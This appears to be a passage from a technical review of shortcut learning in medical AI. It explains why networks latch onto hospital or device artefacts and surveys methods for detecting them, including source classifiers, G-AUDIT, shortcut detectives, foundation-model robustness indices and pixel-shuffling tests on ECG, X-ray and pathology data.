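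On an ECG, a 25 Hz filter alters every beat in all twelve leads, while a heart attack may show in only a few leads. That could make the filter more available than the disease. A notch filter's gap at 50 Hz affects only a tiny part of the signal, so a network might not learn to use it, even if the gap perfectly predicted the hospital. Both ideas are guesses, because Hermann and colleagues did not test ECGs.

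### Where the explanations disagree

Puli and colleagues argue that the earlier accounts are incomplete. They say simplicity bias describes early training and cases where one feature is simpler than the other, but the two features in their task were equally simple. They also show that an assumption of the gradient starvation proof fails in this task, although the penalty from the same work still reduces reliance on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues object that "strength" in the starvation theory mixes predictivity with availability.

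Two of the accounts seem to contradict each other about margins. Shah and colleagues found that networks end up with very small margins because they ignore features that would keep the classes further apart. Puli and colleagues attribute the preference for artefacts to the pursuit of large margins. Pezeshki and colleagues partly reconcile the two by arguing that training maximises the margin between the network's internal representations. A boundary can be far from every image's representation and still pass close to the images themselves.

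The results for linear models also differ. Hermann and colleagues found little bias in them, while Puli and colleagues' linear model failed badly. The difference probably comes from the data. Puli and colleagues' records contained random noise that the model could use to fit exceptions. Hermann and colleagues' synthetic records had no separate noise, and their classes overlapped, so a linear model could not have fitted every label.

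*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the label, so availability and predictivity are hard to separate in practice. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared training methods on digit images with an extra pixel that indicated the label. Ordinary gradient descent did better than a newer method called Muon when the pixel was faint, because gradient descent's simplicity bias favoured the digit. When the pixel was bright, the same bias favoured the pixel, and Muon did better.

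The amount of data also affects which rule a network learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest total description of a rule and the labels it fails to predict. A complicated rule takes more bits to describe, so it shortens the total only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds. Networks trained on the paper's partly synthetic data moved from simple to complex features in the order the theory predicts.

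An artefact that predicts the label correctly 95% of the time leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty per record. If a perfect disease rule took 10,000 more bits to describe than the artefact, it would shorten the total description only above roughly 35,000 records. If the source fully determines the label, the artefact leaves no uncertainty, so the disease rule would give a longer description however many records came from the same sources.

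### How shortcuts and memorised records fit together

A network that relies on an artefact still gets some training records wrong, such as the few sick patients from a hospital that mostly supplied healthy ones. A large network can memorise these exceptions one by one, as well as memorising the mark shared by the whole dataset.

Shah and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their networks used a feature that predicted the correct label only 95% of the time, yet they scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on the training data. The networks must have fitted most of the exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new records.

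Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied how a network's size affects its reliance on artefacts. An overparameterised model has more than enough capacity to fit every training record. They trained networks of different widths on the celebrity photographs, giving extra weight to rare groups such as blond men. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the group it did worst on. The largest networks fitted every training photograph and had a lower average error, but they misclassified more than 60% of their worst group.

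Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours solutions that memorise as few records as possible. In one synthetic dataset of 3,000 records, the artefact disagreed with the label in 300. A model using the main feature, which was noisy, would have misclassified about 480 (16%). Relying on the artefact therefore left fewer records to memorise. When they replaced the artefact with noise, large models no longer did worse on the rare groups.

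A small network is not necessarily safe. Networks of every size did badly on rare groups when training gave those groups no extra weight, and simpler models did not generalise better on COVID-19 X-rays.

In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of memorisation by adding or removing noise specific to each record, which makes memorisation possible. They gave a model a reliable main feature and a larger shortcut that was right 90% of the time. Without this noise, the model learned the shortcut first and still misclassified the exceptions. It could fit them only by giving the main feature more weight, and it ended up classifying new records correctly.

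With the noise present, the model memorised the exceptions instead. The training loss went to zero while the model still relied on the shortcut, which left almost no gradient for learning the main feature. Bayat and colleagues proved both outcomes for linear models, under conditions that include a very large training set. They conclude that a spurious correlation alone does not always cause poor generalisation, and that the damage comes from combining it with memorisation.

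That conclusion depends on the main feature being good enough to predict every label. In the worked example at the start of this section, the disease feature was weak and the best model relied on the artefact without memorising individual patients, so preventing memorisation would not have helped.

Bayat and colleagues also looked for memorisation in real photographs. They measured how much more probability a model gives to a photograph's correct label when the photograph is in the training set than when it is left out. In the Waterbirds dataset, photographs of waterbirds on land scored higher than those of waterbirds on water, as the theory predicts. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that a small portion of a network's neurons memorises these rare examples, which leads to high accuracy on them in training but poor accuracy in testing.

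A network can memorise individual ECGs because the 60,000 numbers in each one include muscle noise, baseline drift and amplifier noise that never repeat exactly. If 95% of a hospital's patients are healthy, a network could learn to recognise the hospital, label its patients healthy by default, and memorise the 5% who are sick. It would score 100% in training and about 95% on an internal test at that hospital, where it would miss most of the sick patients.

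### What researchers have checked on medical data

The experiments so far used synthetic data or everyday photographs. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) used chest X-rays to test the related idea that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier for the network to learn than the disease.

The first test used pairs of stacked images, in which either half predicted the label perfectly. When the spurious half was easier to learn, accuracy on the other half alone fell to about 50% in two of three comparisons and to 69% in the third. Accuracy stayed above 98% when the spurious half was harder to learn. An artefact that perfectly predicts the diagnosis can therefore do little harm if it is harder to learn than the signs of disease.

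They measured difficulty by prediction depth. After each layer of the network, a simple classifier compares the network's internal representation of a record with those of training records and predicts a label from the closest matches. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this label stays the same. Early layers tend to pick up easy features such as edges and textures, so a low prediction depth means the record was easy to classify.

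Murali and colleagues trained one network on COVID-19 X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. For a second network, 90% of the pneumonia images came from one collection and 90% of the healthy images from another. Both networks had 121 layers, but the first four were enough to determine many of their predictions. Heat maps showed that areas outside the lungs influenced these early layers. This pattern was visible by the second pass through the training data, but the networks' accuracy did not reveal it.

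They found a weaker version of this pattern within the NIH X-rays when they trained a network to detect a collapsed lung. Doctors treat this condition with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray. A drain is a sign of treatment, not a recording artefact, but a network can use it as a shortcut in the same way. The network's AUROC was 0.94 when the sick patients had drains and 0.74 when they didn't, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons. The average prediction depth was 53 layers for the set with drains and 75 for the set without. Some of the gap may exist because patients with drains differed in other ways, such as the severity of their condition.

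These results support the claim that networks learn easy shortcuts early, but they don't show which mechanism keeps a network from learning the disease later. Murali and colleagues did not measure starved gradients, margins or memorised exceptions in the X-rays. A low prediction depth is only a warning sign of a shortcut, because an obvious disease would also produce a low depth.

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) had more control over the shortcut, because it added artificial shortcuts that matched the diagnosis perfectly to medical images. Faint noise across the whole image made the network overconfident from its earliest layers, while marks confined to one area had a large effect only in later layers. Filters and resampling change a whole ECG, so they may behave more like the noise, although the experiment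 did not include ECGs.

Real medical networks don't always ignore the disease as completely as Shah and colleagues' networks ignored complicated features. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget et al. (2024) examined a network that detected enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. Their heat maps showed that it used both the heart itself and pacemakers, which are more common in these patients but do not cause the enlargement.

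## Can a model tell where a record came from?

A network can use a hospital's mark as a shortcut only if it can detect the mark. Researchers test this by training a source classifier, a model that predicts a record's origin instead of its diagnosis. They can use the same kind of network and the same records as for a diagnostic model, and change only the labels.

### Building a source classifier

The first step is to choose records from similar patients, because differences in disease can reveal where a record came from. With Zech and colleagues' chest X-rays, a perfect pneumonia detector could label every image with pneumonia "Mount Sinai" and all the others "NIH". It would be right for the 34.2% of Mount Sinai images that showed pneumonia and the 98.8% of NIH images that didn't, an average of 66.5%, without using any artefacts. Using only healthy patients, or the same mix of diagnoses from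 each hospital, prevents this.

Patients from each source should also match in age and sex. The larger networks in *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* identified a patient's sex from the ECG with 88% to 90% accuracy and estimated age with an average error of less than seven years. If one hospital's patients are older, a source classifier could therefore use signs of age in the ECG to identify the hospital.

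The researchers then divide the patients into a training group and a test group. As in any internal test, no patient should be in both. They train the network on the first group, with the hospital's name as the label, and measure how often it predicts the right hospital for patients in the test group.

That result needs comparing with chance, which depends on the size of each source. If one of five hospitals supplied 80% of the records, a network that always predicted that hospital would have an accuracy of 80%. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the share of records classified correctly from each hospital, which gives 20% for the same network. Another option is the F1 score, which combines the share of a hospital's records that the network identified with the share of its predictions for that hospital that were correct. Averaged over the five hospitals, it would be 18%.

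A model can also score well by luck when the test set is small. With 20 records from two hospitals, guessing gets between 30% and 70% right about 96% of the time. Researchers can measure the effect of luck by shuffling the hospital labels, training the network again and seeing how well it scores when the labels are unrelated to the records.

### Results on ECGs, X-rays and pathology slides

In 2026, Mørch-Pedersen, Nørregaard and Graff trained a neural network to identify which study an ECG came from. They used 70,075 twelve-lead ECGs from four Danish studies and the UK Biobank, a large British health study. In five-fold cross-validation, the network identified the right study for 93.4% of the ECGs. Its F1 score was lower, at 77.1%, which suggests that it was less accurate on the smaller studies.

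The researchers could not explain how the network identified the origin of the ECGs from any factor they knew about, including the ECG device, its software, and the patients' age, sex and other illnesses. The network may have used something that nobody recorded, such as a filter setting, a habit of electrode placement or a step in preparing the files. It may also have used differences between the patients that the health data didn't capture. Either way, matching the patients and machines on recorded factors would probably not have hidden where these ECGs came from.

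Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, repeated this test on four public collections of chest X-rays, three American and one Spanish. They used only images taken from back to front, because hospitals differ in how often they use each view. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The network correctly identified the source of 100% of the images from two collections, 99.9% from a third and 89.7% from CheXpert, the Stanford collection.

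The researchers conclude that the network identified where images came from using signals unrelated to disease. Their test doesn't quite establish this, because they did not match the diagnoses across collections. About 75% of the images from the Spanish collection were normal, compared with 23% of those from CheXpert. However, their figures imply that if each image has one of their six labels, a classifier given only the label could reach a balanced accuracy of at most 38%, compared with the network's 97%.

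Age could have helped a little more. In the Spanish collection, 63% of the patients were over 65, against 12% in the NIH one. Among the three collections that report age, using only a patient's age group, out of three, to predict the source would give a balanced accuracy of up to 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. Neither clue comes close to explaining 97%, so the network must have relied mostly on something else. It could have been as simple as lettering, since the example images from all four collections have text printed on them.

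Schmitt, Maron and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Variables in Deep Learning Digital Pathology*, designed their tests to separate some of the possible causes. They collected 427 slides of melanoma, a skin cancer, from five German institutes, with one slide per patient. Every slide had the same diagnosis, so the networks could not use differences in diagnosis to identify a slide's origin. They also kept the training short so that the networks would learn only prominent differences.

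To isolate the effect of the scanner, researchers scanned the same 54 slides on two makes of machine and adjusted the images to the same resolution. A network identified the scanner correctly for every test slide. The tissue was identical, so the differences it detected must have come from the scanners' hardware or software.

Schmitt and colleagues isolated the effect of the institute by using slides from four institutes that had all gone through the same make of scanner and the same image processing. Their network identified the institute with a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. (The paper's abstract gives 100% for slide origin, but its results table shows that this was the score for identifying the scanner.) They attribute the result to the way each institute cuts, preserves and stains its tissue. Differences between the institutes' patients may also have contributed,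 because another of their networks could distinguish people aged 48 or under from people over 78 with a balanced accuracy of 87.5%.

They also tested whether a network could identify when an institute had prepared a slide. For slides from Kiel, the balanced accuracy was 83.5% for distinguishing 2015 from 2017, but only 56.7% for 2016 from 2018. A sudden change, such as a new staining recipe, could explain why some pairs of years were so much easier to separate. Slides from a single hospital can therefore differ detectably by year, and a model could use that difference as a shortcut if the hospital collected its patients in one year and its controls in another.

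The lowest score in this test, 56.1% for one pair of years at a Heidelberg institute, is weak evidence that the network learned anything. The published confidence interval, 52.7% to 59.5%, reflects variation across five training runs, not across different sets of slides. The institute supplied only 81 slides in total, and 81 coin tosses would come up at least 56% heads about one time in seven.

### Checks that need no image or ECG model

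A source classifier doesn't show whether the origin predicts the diagnosis. Metadata can answer that question.

The simplest check is a site-only score, which ranks patients by hospital alone, as in the earlier example with two hospitals. Each test patient's score is the share of training patients from the same hospital who have the disease.

The two ECG collections in *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* show why this is worth checking before merging data. Heart attacks accounted for about 5.8% of 44,370 emergency visits in Skåne, a region of Sweden, and 25.1% of 21,748 ECGs in PTB-XL, an older public collection. The study kept the collections separate when training models to detect heart attacks. If it had pooled them, a score based only on which collection an ECG came from would have reached an AUROC of 0.70, and any network that could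 tell the collections apart could have used that shortcut.

A site-only score treats each hospital as a unit, so it misses links between metadata and diagnosis within a hospital. Predicting the diagnosis from more detailed metadata can find some of these links. The same study tested for them by predicting the Swedish patients' heart attacks from details of the ECG machine. It used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees and can pick up combinations of details, such as one brand of machine in one department. The forest's AUROC was 0.495, no better than chance, while the networks that read the ECGs scored up to 0.85.

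This is strong evidence against a shortcut through the recorded machine details. The test sets had 12,743 visits, about 740 of them with heart attacks. If the check used all of these, chance alone would move the AUROC by only about 0.02 either way, so even a fairly weak link would probably have shown up. The result may be due to how the study chose its patients. They all came with chest pain to an emergency department at one of eight hospitals in the same region, so the patients with heart attacks came through the same emergency departments as the others. Studies that take their sick patients from a cardiac ward and their controls from a clinic don't have this protection against shortcuts.

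When metadata shows a clear link between source and diagnosis, a researcher may want to know how much of it a network could exploit. Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues recommend training a baseline model to tell the studies apart and using it to assess how strong the confounding is (the distortion that occurs when the source is tied to the outcome). They say this can help estimate what the result would be without the bias.

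We can estimate how well a model could score by recognising the hospital alone if we replace the true hospital in the site-only score with the one the source classifier predicts. In the two-hospital example, the true hospital gave an AUROC of 0.75, and a source classifier that was right 93.4% of the time at each hospital would give 0.72. If a diagnostic model also scored 0.72 on the pooled data, there would be no reason to think it had learned anything about the disease.

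If the diagnostic model scored 0.85, the comparison would be harder to interpret. Subtracting one AUROC from the other doesn't give the part due to disease, because a model that uses signs of both disease and source could often rank the same pair of patients correctly from either one. Calculating the diagnostic model's AUROC separately within each hospital is more direct, because it only compares patients from the same source.

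### Auditing a whole dataset

A dataset audit combines the site-only score and the source classifier, which measure two different conditions for a shortcut. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration described one such audit, G-AUDIT, in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025). G-AUDIT extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), which covered only medical images, to text and tables. ICT Health reported on G-AUDIT in July 2026 in *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI*.

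G-AUDIT scores every attribute in the metadata, such as the patient's age, the hospital or the image size, on utility and detectability. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis, and detectability is how well a network can predict the attribute from the record itself. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut.

Utility is based on mutual information, MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A). H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis Y, measured in bits, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. In the two-hospital example, 22.5% of all patients are sick, so the uncertainty is 0.77 bits. Knowing the hospital reduces it to 0.63 bits, so the mutual information is 0.14 bits. G-AUDIT adjusts this figure for the number of categories, because an attribute with many values can appear informative by chance.

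To measure detectability, G-AUDIT trains a network to predict the attribute, using cross-validation so that every record gets a prediction from a network that wasn't trained on it. It then calculates the mutual information between the predicted and true values. If the disease affects the record, as a tumour affects a photograph, G-AUDIT trains a separate network for each diagnosis, because a single network might predict the clinic from the tumour. This serves the same purpose as matching the diagnoses in a source classifier.

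The method leaves out this precaution when the label comes after the record, as when doctors' measurements are used to predict whether a patient will die. Grouping patients by outcome can then create a link that wasn't there. In an example from Drenkow and colleagues, patients who died without any injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if injury and disease are unrelated in the hospital as a whole.

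They tried G-AUDIT on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin photographs, with the diagnosis simplified to malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

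Height and width rank near the top, even though Drenkow and colleagues had resized and cropped all the photographs to the same dimensions before the audit. The original size was still detectable, probably because it depends on the camera and the clinic, which leave other marks in the image, or because shrinking a large picture affects its fine detail differently from shrinking a small one.

A utility of 0.05 is hard to interpret, so G-AUDIT includes an optional test of how far a model's performance could fall in the worst case. The researchers add an artificial mark, such as a watermark, that any network can detect. They set how often the mark agrees with the diagnosis so that its utility matches that of the real attribute, and train a diagnostic network on the marked images. They then test the network on images where the mark always points to the wrong diagnosis. For the skin photographs,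 the AUROC fell by about 0.2 at the utilities in the table. A real attribute would probably do less damage, because it is harder to detect than a watermark and its link to the diagnosis is unlikely to reverse completely at a new hospital.

In 34,386 intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values. A missing temperature, for example, appeared as a negative number, which any model could spot. That number is a storage artefact, like the zeros at the ends of a short ECG, and a missing measurement can also reflect how a hospital orders its tests. In doctors' notes, the medical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks.

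G-AUDIT can't show whether an attribute is a legitimate clue. A patient's age has some utility for predicting skin cancer because the disease becomes more common with age, and a doctor would consider it too. Drenkow and colleagues say expert judgement is still necessary for this reason. They also argue that their audit would have automatically detected shortcuts that other researchers found by hand, such as the drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. It could have detected the drains only if somebody had recorded which patients had them.

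### Detectors for one kind of artefact

In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) found a way to search for an artefact that nobody recorded, as long as the researcher can imitate it. They studied the contrast and sharpness of chest X-rays, which depend on the equipment and its image-processing software.

Researchers took 46,894 normal X-rays from a single collection and divided them at random into two halves. They changed the contrast of every image in one half, then trained a network to tell the halves apart. As none of the images showed disease, the network could only learn the change in contrast. They trained a second kind of network the same way, changing sharpness instead of contrast, and called both kinds "shortcut detectives".

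Each detective had to pass two tests before it could be used on a suspect dataset. In the first, it scored COVID-19 X-rays from the Henry Ford hospitals in Michigan, where the positive and negative images came from the same hospitals over the same months. Its AUROC should be close to 0.5 on these images. A higher score could mean that it was picking up the disease, because an infection can make parts of the lungs look hazy and so change the contrast. In the second test, Zhang and colleagues added the artefact to all the positive images or all the negative ones, and the detective had to separate the positives from the negatives perfectly.

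Five network designs all separated the altered images perfectly. On the unaltered Henry Ford images, the contrast detectives scored between 0.47 and 0.49 and the sharpness detectives between 0.49 and 0.56. Zhang and colleagues then applied the detectives to other COVID-19 collections:

| Collection | Sharpness detective | Contrast detective |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx (public, assembled from several sources) | 0.84 | 0.81 |
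| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV (11 Spanish hospitals) | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC (several institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Positive and negative images in COVIDx clearly differ in sharpness and contrast. Zhang and colleagues describe the other three collections as free of these shortcuts, which is a little too strong. Their sharpness detective of the same design scored 0.56 on the supposedly clean Henry Ford images, so the method can't distinguish a small difference from none.

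They also compared 943 X-rays made by an image generator with 1,000 real ones. The contrast detective's AUROC was 0.05. An AUROC this far below 0.5 means the detective ranked nearly every pair in the opposite order, so it separated the two groups as well as a detective with a score of 0.95 would. The generated X-rays looked convincing, but adding them to a training set to make up for a shortage of one diagnosis could introduce a new artefact.

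A COVID-19 model trained on COVIDx reached an internal AUROC of 1.00 but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the three other collections. One trained on the Henry Ford images scored 0.78 internally and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. The detectives' results were therefore a useful warning about COVIDx. However, the comparison can't show how much of the drop came from sharpness and contrast, because the two training sets differed in many other ways and the detectives detect only the artefacts they were trained on.

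### Large pretrained models

Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge collection of records, usually without diagnoses. It converts each record into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A hospital can then train a small diagnostic model on these numbers, which takes far fewer labelled patients. But if the embeddings contain the site signature, every diagnostic model built on them can use it.

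A linear probe tests whether a foundation model's embedding reveals which hospital a record came from. The researcher leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier, which predicts the hospital by multiplying each number in the embedding by a weight and adding up the results. A high score on new patients means that the hospital is easy to extract from the embedding. A diagnostic model could then pick it up too, since its final layer often does the same calculation. A low score is less informative, because a more complicated classifier might still identify the hospital.

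*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), by de Jong and colleagues, looked at ten foundation models for tissue slides. All ten strongly encoded which hospital a slide came from. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could predict the hospital from the embeddings of nine of the models with 93% to 99% accuracy.

A probe doesn't show whether the hospital matters more than the disease in the embedding, so de Jong and colleagues introduced a robustness index. It treats every embedding as a point in space and finds the points closest to it, in their case the nearest 50:

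robustness index = neighbours with the same diagnosis ÷ neighbours from the same hospital

For example, if 30 of a slide's 50 neighbours show the same cancer and 40 come from the same hospital, the index is 30/40, or 0.75. A value below 1 means that more neighbours share the slide's hospital than its cancer type. Neighbours that share both are included in both counts. Only one of the ten models, Virchow2, had an index above 1. Slides from the same hospital also tended to be nearer to each other throughout the whole space, not just among close neighbours.

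The index depends on the test slides as well as the model. On slides divided equally among two cancers and ten hospitals, an embedding made of random numbers would have about 25 neighbours with the same cancer and 5 from the same hospital, for an index of 5. On slides divided equally among five cancers and five hospitals, its index would be 1. It therefore makes sense to compare models only on the same set of slides. PathoROB, a benchmark that includes a robustness index, provides a common set. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses it to evaluate ten models and describes it as covering 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres.

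Kömen and colleagues compared 20 pathology models, and those trained on more data tended to be more robust to the site signature, with a correlation of 0.692. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* gives their robustness scores as 0.463 to 0.877, with no model fully robust. Full robustness on this scale appears to be 1, so the scores can't be compared with de Jong and colleagues' ratios.

That is a fairly strong relationship, but 20 models are too few to estimate it precisely. By a standard approximation, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.87. The models with the most training data may also have had data from more hospitals, larger networks or better training methods, so the amount of data may not be the cause.

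A higher robustness score doesn't necessarily mean a weaker hospital signature, either. Suppose a better model raises the number of neighbours with the same cancer from 30 to 45, while the number from the same hospital stays at 40. The score rises from 0.75 to 1.13, although the slides cluster by hospital just as much as before. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) avoids this problem by proposing a measure based only on which hospital each slide came from. It uses the silhouette index, which compares a point's distance from others in its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. A low silhouette score means that slides from the same hospital don't form tight clusters.

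So larger training sets have probably made disease more prominent relative to the hospital signature, but they haven't removed that signature and may not have weakened it much. These results are all from pathology, where stains vary visibly between laboratories. ECGs have no direct equivalent, so a pretrained ECG model could do better or worse.

### Why detecting the origin isn't the same as using it

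The methods in this section, from source classifiers to robustness scores, show what information is available to a model, but they don't show that the model's diagnosis depends on it.

A linear probe can identify the hospital from an embedding whether or not a diagnostic model uses that information. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one that measures disease and one that is +1 for hospital A and −1 for hospital B. The probe will identify the hospital every time. A diagnostic model that gives the two numbers weights of 1 and 0 ignores the hospital, while one that gives them weights of 1 and 1 scores a patient from hospital A higher than an equally ill patient from hospital B. The probe and the robustness index give the same results in both cases because the embedding is the same.

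A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each slide the most common diagnosis among the slides closest to it in the embedding. It has no trained weights with which to learn to ignore the hospital, so anything that affects the distances can affect the diagnosis. De Jong and colleagues found that the errors in their study came from neighbouring slides of a different cancer from the same hospital. This is evidence that hospital differences harm distance-based classifiers, but a trained layer on top of the same embedding could learn to ignore them.

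Mørch-Pedersen and colleagues found that whether an ECG's origin biases a model's results depends partly on what the model is trained to predict. They compared an outcome that a network can easily read from an ECG, the patient's sex, with one that is difficult to read, diabetes. They also compared outcomes that were equally common in every study with outcomes that were not. The ECGs' origin was detectable in every case, but it biased the results only when the outcome was both difficult to predict and unevenly distributed across the studies.

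The sex result may not hold for every easy outcome, since networks in other experiments relied on an artefact even when another feature predicted the label perfectly. But it means that a source classifier's 93.4% accuracy isn't enough to prove that a diagnostic model trained on the same ECGs relies on artefacts. Proving that requires a test on the diagnostic model itself, such as changing a record's artefact while leaving the patient's heartbeat unchanged.

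## What score survives without the medical signal?

A source classifier can show that records carry traces of the hospital they came from, but not that those traces help predict the diagnosis. A signal-removal test checks this more directly. Researchers destroy the medical content of every record, for example by blacking out the lungs or scrambling the heartbeat, and train a network to predict the diagnosis from what is left. If nothing left is related to the diagnosis, the AUROC on new patients should be close to 0.5. A higher score means that either something else in the record predicts the diagnosis or some medical content survived.

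A network trained on ordinary records might fail on records without the medical signal simply because they are unfamiliar, so the test needs a new network trained on the altered records. Its score shows what a model could learn from the remaining data, but not what the original diagnostic model uses.

### Shuffling the pixels

Ong Ly and colleagues applied a general version of this test to 13 datasets covering 207,487 patients. The data included chest X-rays, CT scans, ECGs, lung sounds and hospital discharge summaries. They shuffled all the pixels of each X-ray, all the samples of each ECG, and both the words in each summary and the letters within each word. They reshuffled every record on every pass through the training data so the network could not learn to work around one fixed order.

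Shuffling the pixels of an image or the samples of a voltage recording preserves only the histogram, which is the number of pixels at each brightness or samples at each voltage. A shuffled X-ray looks like grey static that no doctor could read, but a network could still detect that one scanner makes darker images than another.

The researchers assume that reliable signs of disease depend on how the pixels or samples are arranged, and that whatever a network learns from the histogram won't carry over to another hospital. This gives them a way to forecast a model's performance elsewhere without any outside data:

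estimated external score = internal score − shuffled score + 0.5

The shuffled score is the AUROC of a network trained and tested on shuffled records. The formula treats everything above 0.5 in that score as a shortcut and subtracts it from the internal score.

For MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a hospital in Boston, the internal score was 0.85, averaged over five findings such as an enlarged heart. The shuffled score was 0.63, so the estimate is 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5 = 0.72. (The published figure is 0.73, presumably because of rounding.) The ordinary network scored 0.73 on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. The network trained on shuffled images scored 0.50 on shuffled CheXpert images, which is no better than chance, so what it had learned from brightness in the Boston images did not carry over to the Stanford ones.

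The table shows all 11 comparisons:

| Training data | External data | Internal | Shuffled | Estimated | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MIMIC-CXR | NIH | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert | NIH | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert | NIH | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
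| MIMIC-CXR and NIH | CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Public COVID-19 X-rays | Toronto hospitals | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Diagnostic lung CT | CT for planning radiotherapy | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| PTB-XL ECGs | Russian ECGs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Public lung sounds | Lung sounds from Jordan | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Public discharge summaries | Toronto hospitals | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

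On average, the internal score was 0.87, the observed external score was 0.68 and the estimate was 0.64. The internal scores therefore overstated external performance by about 0.2 on average, and the estimates understated it by 0.04.

Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in these averages. Ignoring direction, the estimates differed from the external scores by an average of 0.05 over the 11 comparisons, and the internal scores differed by 0.17. The estimates were much closer, but the external scores don't vary much. Guessing 0.68 every time would have missed by only 0.06 on average, although nobody could have known that number in advance.

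Better evidence for the formula is that it put the comparisons in roughly the right order. Its estimates correlated with the observed scores at about 0.7, while the internal scores correlated with them at about −0.3. These figures are rough because several comparisons share the same data. Some individual results are also too imprecise to test the formula well. The 95% confidence interval for the lung sounds from Jordan ran from 0.38 to 0.81, so almost any estimate would have been consistent with it.

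### Adding a second hospital

Developers often pool data from several hospitals in the hope that the model will learn what the data have in common. Ong Ly and colleagues found that pooling two collections of X-rays did not remove the bias. The shuffled score for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert together was 0.61, between their separate scores. For MIMIC-CXR and NIH together it was 0.68, higher than for MIMIC-CXR alone. The ordinary network trained on that second pair scored 0.69 on CheXpert, while the one trained only on MIMIC-CXR scored 0.73.

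They suggest that the network may first identify which collection an image came from and then apply the shortcuts that work there. Pooling collections can also create a new shortcut when a label is more common in one collection than in another. About 17% of the MIMIC-CXR images are labelled as showing an enlarged heart, compared with 2.5% of the NIH images, so recognising the collection helps to predict the label.

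Two hospitals may be too few. The researchers point to a COVID-19 study that used data from 20 hospitals. Its model reached an AUROC above 0.92 and generalised well to independent sites.

### Where the forecast goes wrong

The formula's largest error was for ECGs. The network had to recognise hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle) and conduction disturbances (abnormal spread of the electrical signal through the heart) in PTB-XL. It scored 0.90 on ordinary ECGs and 0.88 on shuffled ones, so the formula predicted a score of 0.52 on the Russian ECGs, barely better than chance. The observed score was 0.70.

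A likely reason is that the histogram of an ECG contains medical information. Suppose a heart beats once a second and produces a triangular QRS spike 1 mV tall and 0.08 seconds wide. The voltage is above 0.5 mV for 4% of the time and never above 1 mV. If thicker muscle doubles the height of the spike, the voltage is above 0.5 mV for 6% of the time and above 1 mV for 4%. If a conduction problem instead widens the spike to 0.12 seconds, the voltage is above 0.5 mV for 6% of the time but still never above 1 mV. A network could tell these three hearts apart even from fully shuffled samples. Ong Ly and colleagues scaled each lead using figures for the whole population, not for each patient, which preserved differences in spike height between patients.

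Their published algorithm also appears to use the same random order for all the leads in a record. If so, the voltages from each instant stay together, which would preserve the overall direction of the heart's electrical signal. Doctors also use that direction to diagnose both problems.

The network trained on shuffled PTB-XL records scored 0.60 on shuffled Russian ones, the highest such score in the study (the others were between 0.45 and 0.53). So some of what it learned from the voltages carried over. That could be signs of disease, but both collections came from Schiller machines, so shared equipment could have contributed.

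The observed 0.70 is uncertain too. The Russian test set had only 157 patients. All of them had at least one of the two problems, and only 15 did not have hypertrophy. The confidence interval ran from 0.62 to 0.79, which still excludes the estimate of 0.52.

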